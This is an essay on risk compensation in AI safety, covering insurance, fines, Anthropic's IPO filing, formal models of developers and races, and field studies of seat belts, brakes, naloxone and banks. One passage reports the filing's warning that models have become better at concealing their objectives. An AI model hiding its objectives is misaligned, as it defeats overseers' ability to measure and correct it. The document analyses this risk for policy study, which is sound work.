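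Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The insurer WR Berkley proposed excluding any claim that results from the use of AI in any form, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents and fear extremely high costs, as EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) explains.

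Specialist AI insurance policies have upper limits of $25 million to $50 million, according to CSIS. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of coverage. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright lawsuit, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that both companies have considered using investors' money to settle claims.

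An uninsured developer pays its own claims, so it has more to lose from an incident than an insured one and should be more cautious, at least about damages that would not bankrupt it. But developers also cap their liability in contracts, which passes much of the remaining risk to business customers.

Insurance may matter most for risk compensation among those customers. CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. It recommends licensing independent organizations to verify AI systems so that insurers can tell which risks are well managed, and it expects better insurance both to reduce harm and to speed up adoption. Much like insurance among experts, verification could remove a limit on deployment by making individual failures insurable. However, a single faulty model could produce thousands of related claims at once, and insurers can't eliminate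 that risk by pooling it.

How insurers charge for coverage would affect the result. Economists distinguish care, such as how cautiously someone drives each mile, from activity, such as how many miles they drive. Trout concentrates on care, which is often harder for insurers to assess, but risk compensation is largely a question of activity. If a developer gets a discount for installing a monitor and pays a flat annual premium, it can double its use of the AI system without paying more for coverage. A premium that rises with the number of tasks and the system's autonomy would preserve some of the restraint on use.

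### Fines, customers and investors

Regulators can penalize a developer even if no victim sues. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. If revenue stayed at that level for a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, or 1.5% of the money the company has on hand.

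The cap on the fine depends on turnover and stays the same however much damage an incident does, so the fine adds little deterrence against the worst disasters. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which could cost the provider much more than the fine.

Losing customers could also be expensive. If an incident cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue for a year, it would lose about $6.7 billion at the same revenue pace, more than three times the maximum fine. Revenue gives a developer a strong reason to prevent failures that customers notice, and also a reason to expand once a tool makes those failures rare.

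Anthropic described many of these dangers in its S-1, the document a company must file before first selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Anthropic also warned that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. Perceived risk could then fall while residual risk does not.

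Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. That is expected in a document written for investors, but it also illustrates that shareholders have no financial reason to want restraint when the harm never reaches them.

Restraint also carries business risks. Anthropic warned investors that delaying or restricting a model could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Yet its shares rose roughly 7% at the market open on November 30, 2026, after it announced a delay in training its next model (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026).

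Perhaps investors thought the delay would prevent a costly incident. But one morning's share price is weak evidence, because rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, and a six-week delay may be too short to cost much revenue. If investors do reward caution, developers can hold back more, and a convincing safety tool could then lead them to relax more of that caution.

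### Mission and personal safety

A developer may also hold back for non-financial reasons. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects most of the directors. On other shareholder matters, the founders control 50.1% of the votes through a special share that carries no right to profits.

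This structure allows the people in charge to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't guarantee that they will. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely and notes that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. In October 2026, Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The company announced a delay of its own a month later, so the filing was an imperfect guide to its behavior.

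A sincere mission could make compensation stronger than in the finance model. A developer that holds back to protect the public has a reason to deploy more when a tool makes the public safer, even if its own legal exposure stays the same. But if it cares about total harm, it will also count the harm from each additional deployment, which a company interested only in profit would ignore. It may also see deployment as part of its mission. Amodei argues that a safety-focused company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry, which is a reason to keep releasing competitive models.

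An AI developer's leaders and staff would also be among the victims of a global catastrophe, and limited liability can't protect them from that. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Trout describes the same estimate as the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization. Either version implies a personal danger that is absent from the finance model, where experts can lose only their wealth.

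But self-preservation gives each leader a reason to avoid only a tiny share of the harm, the loss of one life out of about eight billion. Holding back also does little to protect them if their rivals press ahead. Trout adds that leaders who believe the winner of the race will decide humanity's future have a reason to go faster. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident.

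Fear for their own lives gives developers a reason for restraint, and good news about safety can weaken that restraint even if the news is wrong. Trout lists overconfidence among the industry's problems, along with the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates a prize wins it. Similarly, if several developers judge the same safety monitor, the one that overrates it most could tend to expand first.

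## Models of how developers respond to safer systems

A developer with a new safety tool can keep its product as it is and have lower risk, or release something more capable at roughly the same risk as before. Economists and political scientists have modeled this choice both for a single developer and for several in competition. In the simplest model, better safety can make a catastrophe more likely even if the developer understands the risk perfectly and has no rivals.

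### A single developer

That model comes from *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024), an Effective Altruism Forum post by an economist. One of its examples is training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. This makes the models more reliable, so it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous ones.

The model has three quantities. *S* is the amount of safety work behind the system. *C* combines how capable the system is with how widely the developer deploys it, and *C* = 0 is the highest level that carries no risk of catastrophe. *k* is how much better the developer considers life at *C* = 0 than a catastrophe. Trammell measures *C* and *k* in units of value to the developer, so raising *C* by one unit makes the developer one unit better off.

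Outsiders do the safety work first, and the developer then chooses *C*. If the developer had to choose *C* first, it could not respond to the safety work, and every safety improvement would reduce risk by its full amount. The developer also does no safety work of its own that the outsiders' work could crowd out.

The chance of survival, meaning that no catastrophe happens, is

*P* = exp(−*C*/*S*),

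where exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Doubling capability and safety work together leaves the chance of survival unchanged. The developer gets *C* + *k* if the world survives and nothing if it does not, so its expected utility is

exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*).

A small increase in *C* raises the payoff from survival by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/*S*. The developer keeps adding capability until the two are equal, which happens at *C* = *S* − *k*. (If *S* is less than *k*, it stays at zero.) Putting that choice back into the survival formula gives

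*P* = exp(−(1 − *k*/*S*)).

If *k* is positive, this falls as *S* rises. The table shows the result for *k* = 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 3.

| Safety work (*S*) | Capability chosen, no limit | Survival, no limit | Survival, capability capped at 3 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
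| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 0.90 |

When *S* doubles from 2 to 4, the developer wants *C* + *k* to double from 2 to 4 as well. Since *k* stays at 1, *C* has to triple, from 1 to 3. The risk per unit of capability halves, but the developer takes on three times as many units. The elasticity, calculated as a ratio of logarithms, is about 1.6, well above the break-even value of one.

The developer's expected utility rises from 1.21 to 1.89, but people who gain nothing from the extra capability are simply worse off, because their chance of survival drops from 61% to 47%.

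If *k* were zero, meaning the developer considered life without AI just as bad as a catastrophe, the chance of survival would stay at 37% however much safety work anyone did. Safety work would raise that chance only if the developer considered life without AI worse than a catastrophe.

### What changes when capability has a limit

The unlimited case is unrealistic because more capability costs money, and at some point a developer would stop adding it even if it were perfectly safe. With a cap of 3, the developer reaches the limit at *S* = 4, and all safety work beyond that point reduces risk.

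Survival is therefore U-shaped, falling as safety work makes risky systems worth deploying and rising again once developers have nothing left to add. Guest and colleagues (2023) had already discussed this informally as "the dangerous valley problem", but without a formal model they could not estimate how wide the valley is. In the capped example it is fairly wide. Starting from *S* = 2, safety work has to triple before survival gets back to 61%, and any smaller improvement leaves the world less safe than before.

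The hard cap makes the developer's response stop suddenly at *S* = 4, which Trammell considers implausible. In reality, the value of extra capability probably declines gradually, so a safety improvement always leads to at least a little more capability.

A reader also objected that some useful applications of AI surely pose no threat of catastrophe, whereas the formula makes risk rise from the first unit of *C*. Trammell replied that *C* = 0 already represents the most capable harmless system, and that a survival curve that starts flat gives similar results. One such curve is *P* = 1 − *C*²/*S*. With *k* = 0, the developer always picks the capability at which survival is two thirds. With *k* = 1, survival falls from 0.89 at *S* = 1 to 0.80 at *S* = 5 and 0.75 at *S* = 16, so the perverse effect remains but is milder.

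### Safety work as a price cut

Trammell explains the result with the example of a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. If better farming makes carrots cheaper, the shopper will probably buy more carrots. A shopper who thinks one vegetable is as good as the other will also buy fewer potatoes, while one who wants a fixed ratio of the two in a stew will use some of the savings to buy more potatoes.

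An AI developer chooses between capability and survival much as a consumer chooses between two goods. Doubling safety, *S*, lets it have twice as much capability at the same chance of survival, so each added unit of capability lowers that chance by half as much. When *k* is positive, the developer values survival even with no capability, which makes it more willing to substitute one for the other. It then responds to greater safety by adding so much capability that its chance of survival falls.

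Some safety tools work differently. Suppose *S* is 4, so the developer chooses *C* = 3 and survival is 47%. A new tool then makes systems with a capability of up to 1 completely safe but does nothing for more powerful ones. Staying at 3 gives the developer an expected utility of 1.89, while a safe system at 1 gives it 2. The developer therefore moves down to 1, and survival rises to 100%. The tool has reduced how much capability the developer must give up to survive, and the developer's response adds to the benefit.

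In Trammell's model, a developer is likely to more than offset a safety improvement by deploying more when two conditions both hold. It must prefer life without the system to a catastrophe, and it must be showing a great deal of restraint. Almost everyone meets the first condition, so most of the disagreement is about the second.

Trammell illustrates the second condition with drugs. Heroin is apparently more enjoyable than alcohol, but far fewer people use it because it is so dangerous. If someone made it as safe as alcohol, it would probably become more popular than alcohol is now and eventually kill more people than alcohol does, which is already more than heroin kills today.

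Trammell guesses that people usually offset only part of a safety improvement by taking more risks, and doesn't claim that such improvements usually backfire. If they did, most safety work in other fields would have made things worse, which is hard to believe. Often people aren't holding back much in the first place, and even those who are take time to respond. Until they do, the improvement reduces risk by the full amount.

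### Overrated tools

So far the developer has known exactly how safe its system is. Suppose *S* is 2, but the developer believes it is 4. It chooses the capability that would suit an *S* of 4, and survival drops from 61% to 22%. The table compares this with other combinations, again with *k* = 1 and no limit on capability.

| Actual *S* | Believed *S* | Capability chosen | Survival |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
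| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.78 |

A useless tool that everyone believes works does much more damage than a good tool that everyone judges correctly. The best outcome comes from a good tool whose benefits the developer doesn't notice, though it is hard to see how a developer could adopt a tool without forming some opinion of it. An evaluation that showed the useless tool didn't work would raise survival from 22% back to 61%. One reader of Trammell's post similarly argued that when a measure achieves much less than people think, it is worth publicizing that.

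General overconfidence differs from overrating a particular tool. If a developer always believes *S* is twice its true value, survival is lower at every level of safety work, but a real improvement in *S* from 2 to 4 still lowers survival, from 22% to 17%. Compensation is stronger when the developer overestimates how much the tool has improved safety, and weaker when it underestimates the improvement.

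Overestimating a safety tool can raise total risk even at elasticities that would otherwise be harmless. Suppose a developer believes a monitor removes 90% of the risk per deployment, but it removes only 50%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the tenfold fall in perceived risk multiplies deployment by the square root of 10, or about 3.16. Actual risk per deployment only halves, so total risk rises by about 58% (3.16 × 0.5 = 1.58). If the monitor had been as good as the developer believed, total risk would have fallen by about 68%.

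For this overrated monitor, the break-even elasticity falls from one to

ln(1 − 0.5) / ln(1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.30.

A fairly unresponsive developer could exceed that. But if the developer in the table had already reached its limit at *C* = 1, believing that *S* was 4 would change nothing.

### Whether there is restraint to relax

A commenter on Trammell's post worried that casual readers would take the argument as obviously true of AI. The commenter thought developers were not meaningfully holding back and might never do so, in which case safety work would be good and have no perverse effect.

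The commenter could imagine the opposite case, in which everyone holds back and earlier safety research makes them less worried. But the greatest danger might then come from the developer that sees the least risk and presses ahead. Much technical safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes such an outlier less likely. The research could therefore do good in the same case where compensation is a concern.

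Trammell largely agreed about the present. Current systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so safety concerns were not reducing deployment much. Trammell thought this could well change if developers became able to build systems that offered enormous benefits but carried a large risk of catastrophe. Developers would then have much more reason to hold back, and a safety improvement would increase deployment by more. Trammell welcomed research that helps people see the risks clearly, and said the possibility that developers would offset safety improvements by deploying more was a reason to keep safety work focused on such research.

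This exchange took place in May 2024, and Anthropic has since held back frontier models until its classifiers improve. Neither side's forecast depended on the exact formula. They disagreed mainly about how likely developers were to show restraint in the future, which a model of developer behavior can't settle.

Another commenter questioned whether developers want different things from safety researchers. The commenter argued that even people who care mainly about the distant future should accept some risk from AI, since AI could reduce other dangers, so the two groups may differ mostly in how risky they think AI is. Trammell thought their preferences differed too, but accepted that their beliefs could matter more. The logic of compensation stays the same if a developer thinks all risks are smaller by some constant factor, but changes if the two sides disagree about how much additional safety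 work achieves.

### Competitors who share a breakthrough

A developer weighs extra capability against its own view of the risk. If it has rivals, it also has to consider what happens if they expand and it doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company risks losing market share to less cautious competitors if it delays a release for more testing.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe included this pressure in their safety-performance tradeoff model. Modeling Cooperation, which turned the model into a web app, gives the example of a breakthrough that makes many AI systems cheap to align and that every company learns about. A system of any given performance is now safer, but a company that accepts more risk can still build a more capable system and is then more likely to beat its rivals. Every company can now reach higher performance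 at the old level of risk, so each has to expect the others to do so. Competition can therefore leave AI systems as risky as they were before the breakthrough.

The safety gain remains if companies already operate at a performance boundary, where additional performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety are most likely to be there, so in this model safety research can help most when developers are least careful. For more careful companies, small improvements may achieve nothing until the cost of safety falls enough to bring them to the boundary. This is much like the cap in Trammell's model. But a breakthrough could also help researchers push the boundary outward, restoring some compensation.

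The group is more skeptical than Trammell that safety improvements raise risk on net. In its model, this happens only if a particular formula determines who wins the race and the safety improvement works at all levels of performance, a combination the group considers highly unlikely in practice. Trammell's model has no race, but it also assumes that safety work helps at every level of capability, so whether real tools do this matters for both models. For example, a classifier that catches requests for help with known viruses may be of little use against a system that can design new ones.

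In the working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a net increase in risk can occur when two states race to deploy a dangerous technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level by chance in each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Extra power improves a state's odds of winning but also raises the chance of a disaster that hurts both states. At the third level, the technology is perfectly safe.

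The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets −*e*, and each state gets −1 if there is a disaster. The parameter *e*, termed enmity, is below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster. The table applies the paper's equations, with the parameters from its examples, to two states tied at the middle level of knowledge. The weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster per attempt throughout.

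| Risk per attempt of the most powerful version | Chance that the race ends in disaster, low enmity (0.3) | Chance that the race ends in disaster, high enmity (0.6) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 9% | 32% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 7.5% | 8% | 8% |

At low enmity and a 30% risk, both states use the weaker version. When the risk falls to 15%, both switch to the powerful version because each would gain by doing so, and the chance of disaster nearly doubles. Halving the risk again, to 7.5%, brings the chance of disaster slightly below its original level. At high enmity, the states use the powerful version even at a 30% risk, so every safety improvement lowers the chance of disaster.

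Safety improvements therefore still reduce total risk in this model when the competitors are already using the most dangerous version available, or when the improvement is large enough to outweigh the switch to a more dangerous version. The paper proves the basic pattern for tied states under certain conditions, and finds it numerically when one state is ahead. The pattern also holds when there are more than two competitors, or when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. Where several equilibria exist, the paper uses the one with the lowest risk, so the risk from real competitors could be higher.

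In the model, lower enmity never increases the risk of disaster, even though it makes small safety improvements more likely to backfire. Friendlier rivals show more restraint, so a safety tool can reduce it by more.

Stafford and colleagues apply this to weapons that choose targets without human approval. Military powers have refrained from fielding fully autonomous weapons because they fear horrific mistakes, and partial progress on safety might persuade governments to accept the remaining risk. As with the tool that made only the less capable system safe, Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes do more good by making less powerful versions safer, so that states use those instead.

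Being behind can also make a competitor reckless. When enmity between rivals is high, a state that trails but still has a decent chance of winning may gamble on a technology it barely understands. Similarly, players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose the unsafe option more often when they had fallen behind. A safety tool that only the leader can use might therefore lead the laggard to take more risks, if the leader uses it to pull further ahead.

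### Spending on safety and performance

In these races, competitors choose how much risk to accept but not how much to spend on reducing it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × (computing power spent on performance)^*β*

safety = *A* × (computing power spent on safety)^*α* × performance^(−*θ*)

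*A* and *B* measure how productive each kind of spending is, while *α* and *β* measure how well it scales. If *θ* is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster that harms all of them. A developer's safety is its odds of not causing one, so a safety of 9 means a 90% chance of not causing a disaster.

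In this model, the effect of cheaper computing power on safety depends on how well safety scales relative to performance. If a developer doubles its spending on both, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*). With *α* and *β* both at 0.5, this factor is about 1.19 if *θ* is 0.5 but 0.71 if *θ* is 2. Cheaper computing power therefore makes identical developers safer when *θ* is below *α*/*β* and less safe when *θ* is above it.

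A better safety tool would raise *A*, and the same equations imply that developers would then respond in ways that offset part of the safety gain. Suppose two identical developers have *α* and *β* at 0.5 and *θ* at 1, a disaster costs each of them as much as winning is worth, and each starts with a 10% chance of causing one. A tool that makes safety spending about four times as productive would cut that chance to about 2.7% if spending didn't change. But each developer spends 44% less on safety (crowding out) and nearly twice as much on performance (compensation), so the chance falls only to 5%. The two responses reduce the gain by similar amounts and together cancel less than a third of it.

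Safety gains remain in this example because developers have to pay for performance. In Trammell's model, the only drawback of more capability is more risk, so developers respond much more strongly when the risk falls.

Jensen and colleagues also considered giving one developer cheaper computing power than its rivals. A small subsidy can reduce overall safety, but a very large one makes a safe outcome almost certain, because the others can't compete and the favored developer has room to be careful. This result assumes that developers want performance only in order to win. If they also value it for its own sake, the leader may keep pushing ahead. The researchers could not solve the model algebraically, so they tested each claim at many combinations of parameters. Their claims are therefore robust observations rather than theorems.

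Subsidizing the more careful developer can make a disaster more likely. In the model, this often happens when that developer thinks safety is slightly harder to achieve than its rival does, partly because the rival cuts corners to keep up. Free safety tools that save a careful developer money could conceivably have the same effect, though the model was not built to study them.

The number of competitors also affects risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to get there first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. When the same resources are spread over more companies, the industry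 moves faster and puts a larger share of its effort into speed, so AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

When enough companies compete, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda explaining that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. These companies already show little restraint, so a safety tool can't reduce it much, but they also devote little to safety.

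Giving every company more resources always speeds up AGI. It can also make AGI safer when there are few competitors, because companies spend some of the extra on safety, but less safe when there are many. A tool that does routine safety work at lower cost frees up resources, so its effect might also depend on the number of competitors. This is only an extrapolation, because making safety work more productive also changes the tradeoff between safety and speed, which extra money does not.

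In the study, one company can have some influence on others. If it can convincingly commit to going slower and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. A safety tool that weakened such a commitment could therefore lead the company's competitors to speed up as well.

### Pauses and information about rivals

A developer can also respond to risk by stopping. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research sets a threshold below which there is no danger. Once the more advanced company passes it, both companies face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the result is that low risk sustains a perpetual race and high risk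 rules one out.

In this model, a safety tool that made disasters rarer beyond the threshold could therefore lead companies to race when they would otherwise have paused. A tool that raised the threshold might have the opposite effect. When the companies are tied, they pause if they are just above the threshold and race if they are far above it. This is because the chance of disaster rises quickly just past the threshold and more slowly after that, so a company already far beyond it adds less danger by going further. Raising the threshold would bring the companies closer to it, perhaps close enough for both to pause until safety research caught up.

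Companies find it harder to keep a slow pace if they can hide what their systems can do. Evaluations that reveal capabilities might help, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that learning how capable rivals are has opposing effects on states. Those that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. In the paper's model, publishing this information is less risky than letting each state keep its capabilities private, except when a small lead in performance nearly guarantees victory.

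An evaluation can affect deployment even if it doesn't change a developer's view of its own system. If it shows that a rival is further behind than the developer feared, the developer can be more cautious. If it shows that the two are nearly level and a slight lead is enough to win, it could lead both to take more risk.

### Competition for customers

These race models all assume that safety slows a competitor down or makes its product less powerful, which may be wrong for many everyday failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others build competing products with it. The risks include toxic output, misinformation and malicious use. In this model, competition generally leads the product companies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

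The company that supplies the underlying model may still invest too little in safety, because it does not receive the full value its safety work creates for everyone else in the supply chain. Safety gains could therefore last in the products customers compare, while the underlying model gets less protection than the industry would want.

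## Field studies of risk compensation in transport, medicine and finance

Formal models don't determine how strongly people respond when something becomes safer. Economists have been measuring that response in drivers for about fifty years, and more recently in patients, banks and investment funds. Their results conflict less than they appear to, because "evidence of risk compensation" can mean three different things: that people changed their behavior, that the change offset part of the safety gain, or that it was large enough to raise total harm.

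Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found that safer cars led NASCAR drivers to drive more recklessly, but that injuries still fell overall. They studied NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, because many of the same drivers race on the same tracks year after year while their cars get safer. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), they found that a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving, an elasticity of about 0.2. If accidents also rose by 2%, injuries would fall by 8.2% instead of 10%, so the riskier driving would offset nearly a fifth of the gain. It would offset the whole gain only if the elasticity were about one. The headline of Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) suggests, contrary to the study,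 that total harm rose.

### Seat belts and airbags

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to install seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and several other safety features. Peltzman found that these rules had not reduced total road deaths. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, was more cautious about drivers' behavior, describing the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

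Other researchers soon disagreed. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited several studies in which seat belts and the federal design standards had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation, but the equipment's direct benefit was much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no compensation. National trends are weak evidence either way, because incomes, drinking habits and the age of drivers were changing at the same time as the cars.

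State seat belt laws offer a better test, because states adopted them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. Weaker laws, which police could enforce only after stopping the driver for something else, raised it by about 11. Each additional percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year.

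If seat belts made drivers careless, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should have died as belt use rose, because a driver's belt doesn't protect them. Cohen and Einav found no significant effect on their deaths. They also reproduced some earlier findings of compensation and explained them. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts don't make anyone careless. When Cohen and Einav looked only at changes in belt use caused by seat belt laws, the apparent compensation was no longer significant.

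Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019 and found that the stricter laws reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. In one of their models, the reduction grew from about 5% in the first year to almost 9% after four or more years. Growing carelessness among drivers would tend to shrink the benefit over time, although rising belt use could have hidden this. Their main results again show no effect on people outside cars. But when they gave larger states more weight, three of four versions showed more deaths among people outside cars after states tightened an existing law, so a small amount of risk compensation remains possible.

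In one experiment, researchers in the Netherlands asked people who habitually refused to wear a seat belt to put one on. According to ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, these drivers then drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later than they did without a belt. The experiment can't show how much of the belt's protection these changes offset.

In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) followed individual drivers instead of states. They surveyed 1,307 people in Washington State and matched their answers to accident records from 1992 to 1996. During those years, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the researchers concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster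 trips.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The researchers had no data on speed, and their original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. They estimated that airbags cut the chance of such an accident by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. The data therefore fit anything from a fall of about 70% to a rise of about 30%, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that they cannot rule out partial or complete compensation.

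The same footnote cites the gap between the 20% estimate and an engineering prediction of up to 40% as evidence of considerable compensation. But elsewhere, the paper gives 40% as the prediction for deaths and 20% as the prediction for injuries. Compared with the injury prediction, the estimate would show no compensation.

### Anti-lock brakes and racing cars

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) stop a car's wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. Unlike airbags, they change how the car handles, so a driver can use them to go faster on a wet road or follow more closely.

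*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a trial that randomly assigned taxi drivers in Munich to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. Random assignment matters because cautious drivers might otherwise choose the safer cars. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes helped in certain conditions.

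The trial tested psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of "risk homeostasis", which holds that people adjust their behavior until risk returns to the level they are willing to accept. According to Wilde's later account, the taxis with ABS had no fewer accidents than the others. Since ABS had performed well in tests, this suggests that changes in the drivers' behavior offset most or all of the safety benefit.

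The US road safety agency, NHTSA, found nothing similar when it lent people instrumented cars for two months, a month with ABS and a month without. ABS made no significant difference to their speed, following distance or lane changes. A month may be too short for people to learn what the brakes can do, and taxi drivers have more to gain from a faster trip. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, also warn that people may drive differently when they know they are being monitored, and that the most reckless drivers are unlikely to volunteer.

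Racing drivers have even more to gain from taking risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, found that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which is full compensation. Drivers responded more strongly to changes in their chance of surviving a crash.

*Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) used a major NASCAR safety rule as a natural experiment and found that it led to more accidents on the track and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk. Even if a rule like this protects drivers, it can leave other people worse off, because they face the additional accidents without the new protection.

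### Helmets, overdoses and insurance

The evidence on bicycle helmets is mostly against risk compensation. *Bicycle Helmets and Risky Behaviour* (Esmaeilikia et al., 2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether people ride more dangerously when they wear a helmet. Eighteen found no support for the idea, three had mixed results, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory. In many of the studies, helmet wearers rode more safely than other cyclists. But careful people may be more likely to wear helmets, which could hide some risk compensation.

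Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses, but by making them less likely to be fatal, it may lead some people to use more opioids or use them more dangerously. In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, Doleac and Mukherjee (2018) compared US states before and after they passed laws that made naloxone easier to get. They found more opioid-related emergency room visits and thefts after the laws passed, and no overall reduction in opioid deaths.

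*With a Little Help from My Friends* (Rees et al., 2017) also studied naloxone access laws and found that they reduced opioid deaths by 9% to 11%. Critics of Doleac and Mukherjee pointed out that a law doesn't show how much naloxone people received, and that many states passed these laws just as fentanyl, a much more dangerous opioid, was spreading. More emergency room visits could be a good sign, because someone who survives an overdose can go to a hospital.

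The clearest evidence that total harm rose comes from car insurance. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied the US states from 1970 to 1998, when many made insurance compulsory or limited drivers' liability for accidents. They found that insurance increased traffic deaths. Insurance pays for some of the damage from a crash but doesn't protect the people in it, so even a small increase in careless driving raises deaths.

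### Banks and hedge funds

Banks allow a fairly direct test of whether hedging leads to more leverage. Cebenoyan and Strahan (2004), in *Risk Management, Capital Structure and Lending at Banks*, looked at US banks that both bought and sold loans, which lets a bank avoid relying too heavily on a few borrowers without lending less. The banks that did both held less capital than other banks and put more of their assets into risky loans. Among banks with similar capital and lending, those that traded loans were safer and more profitable.

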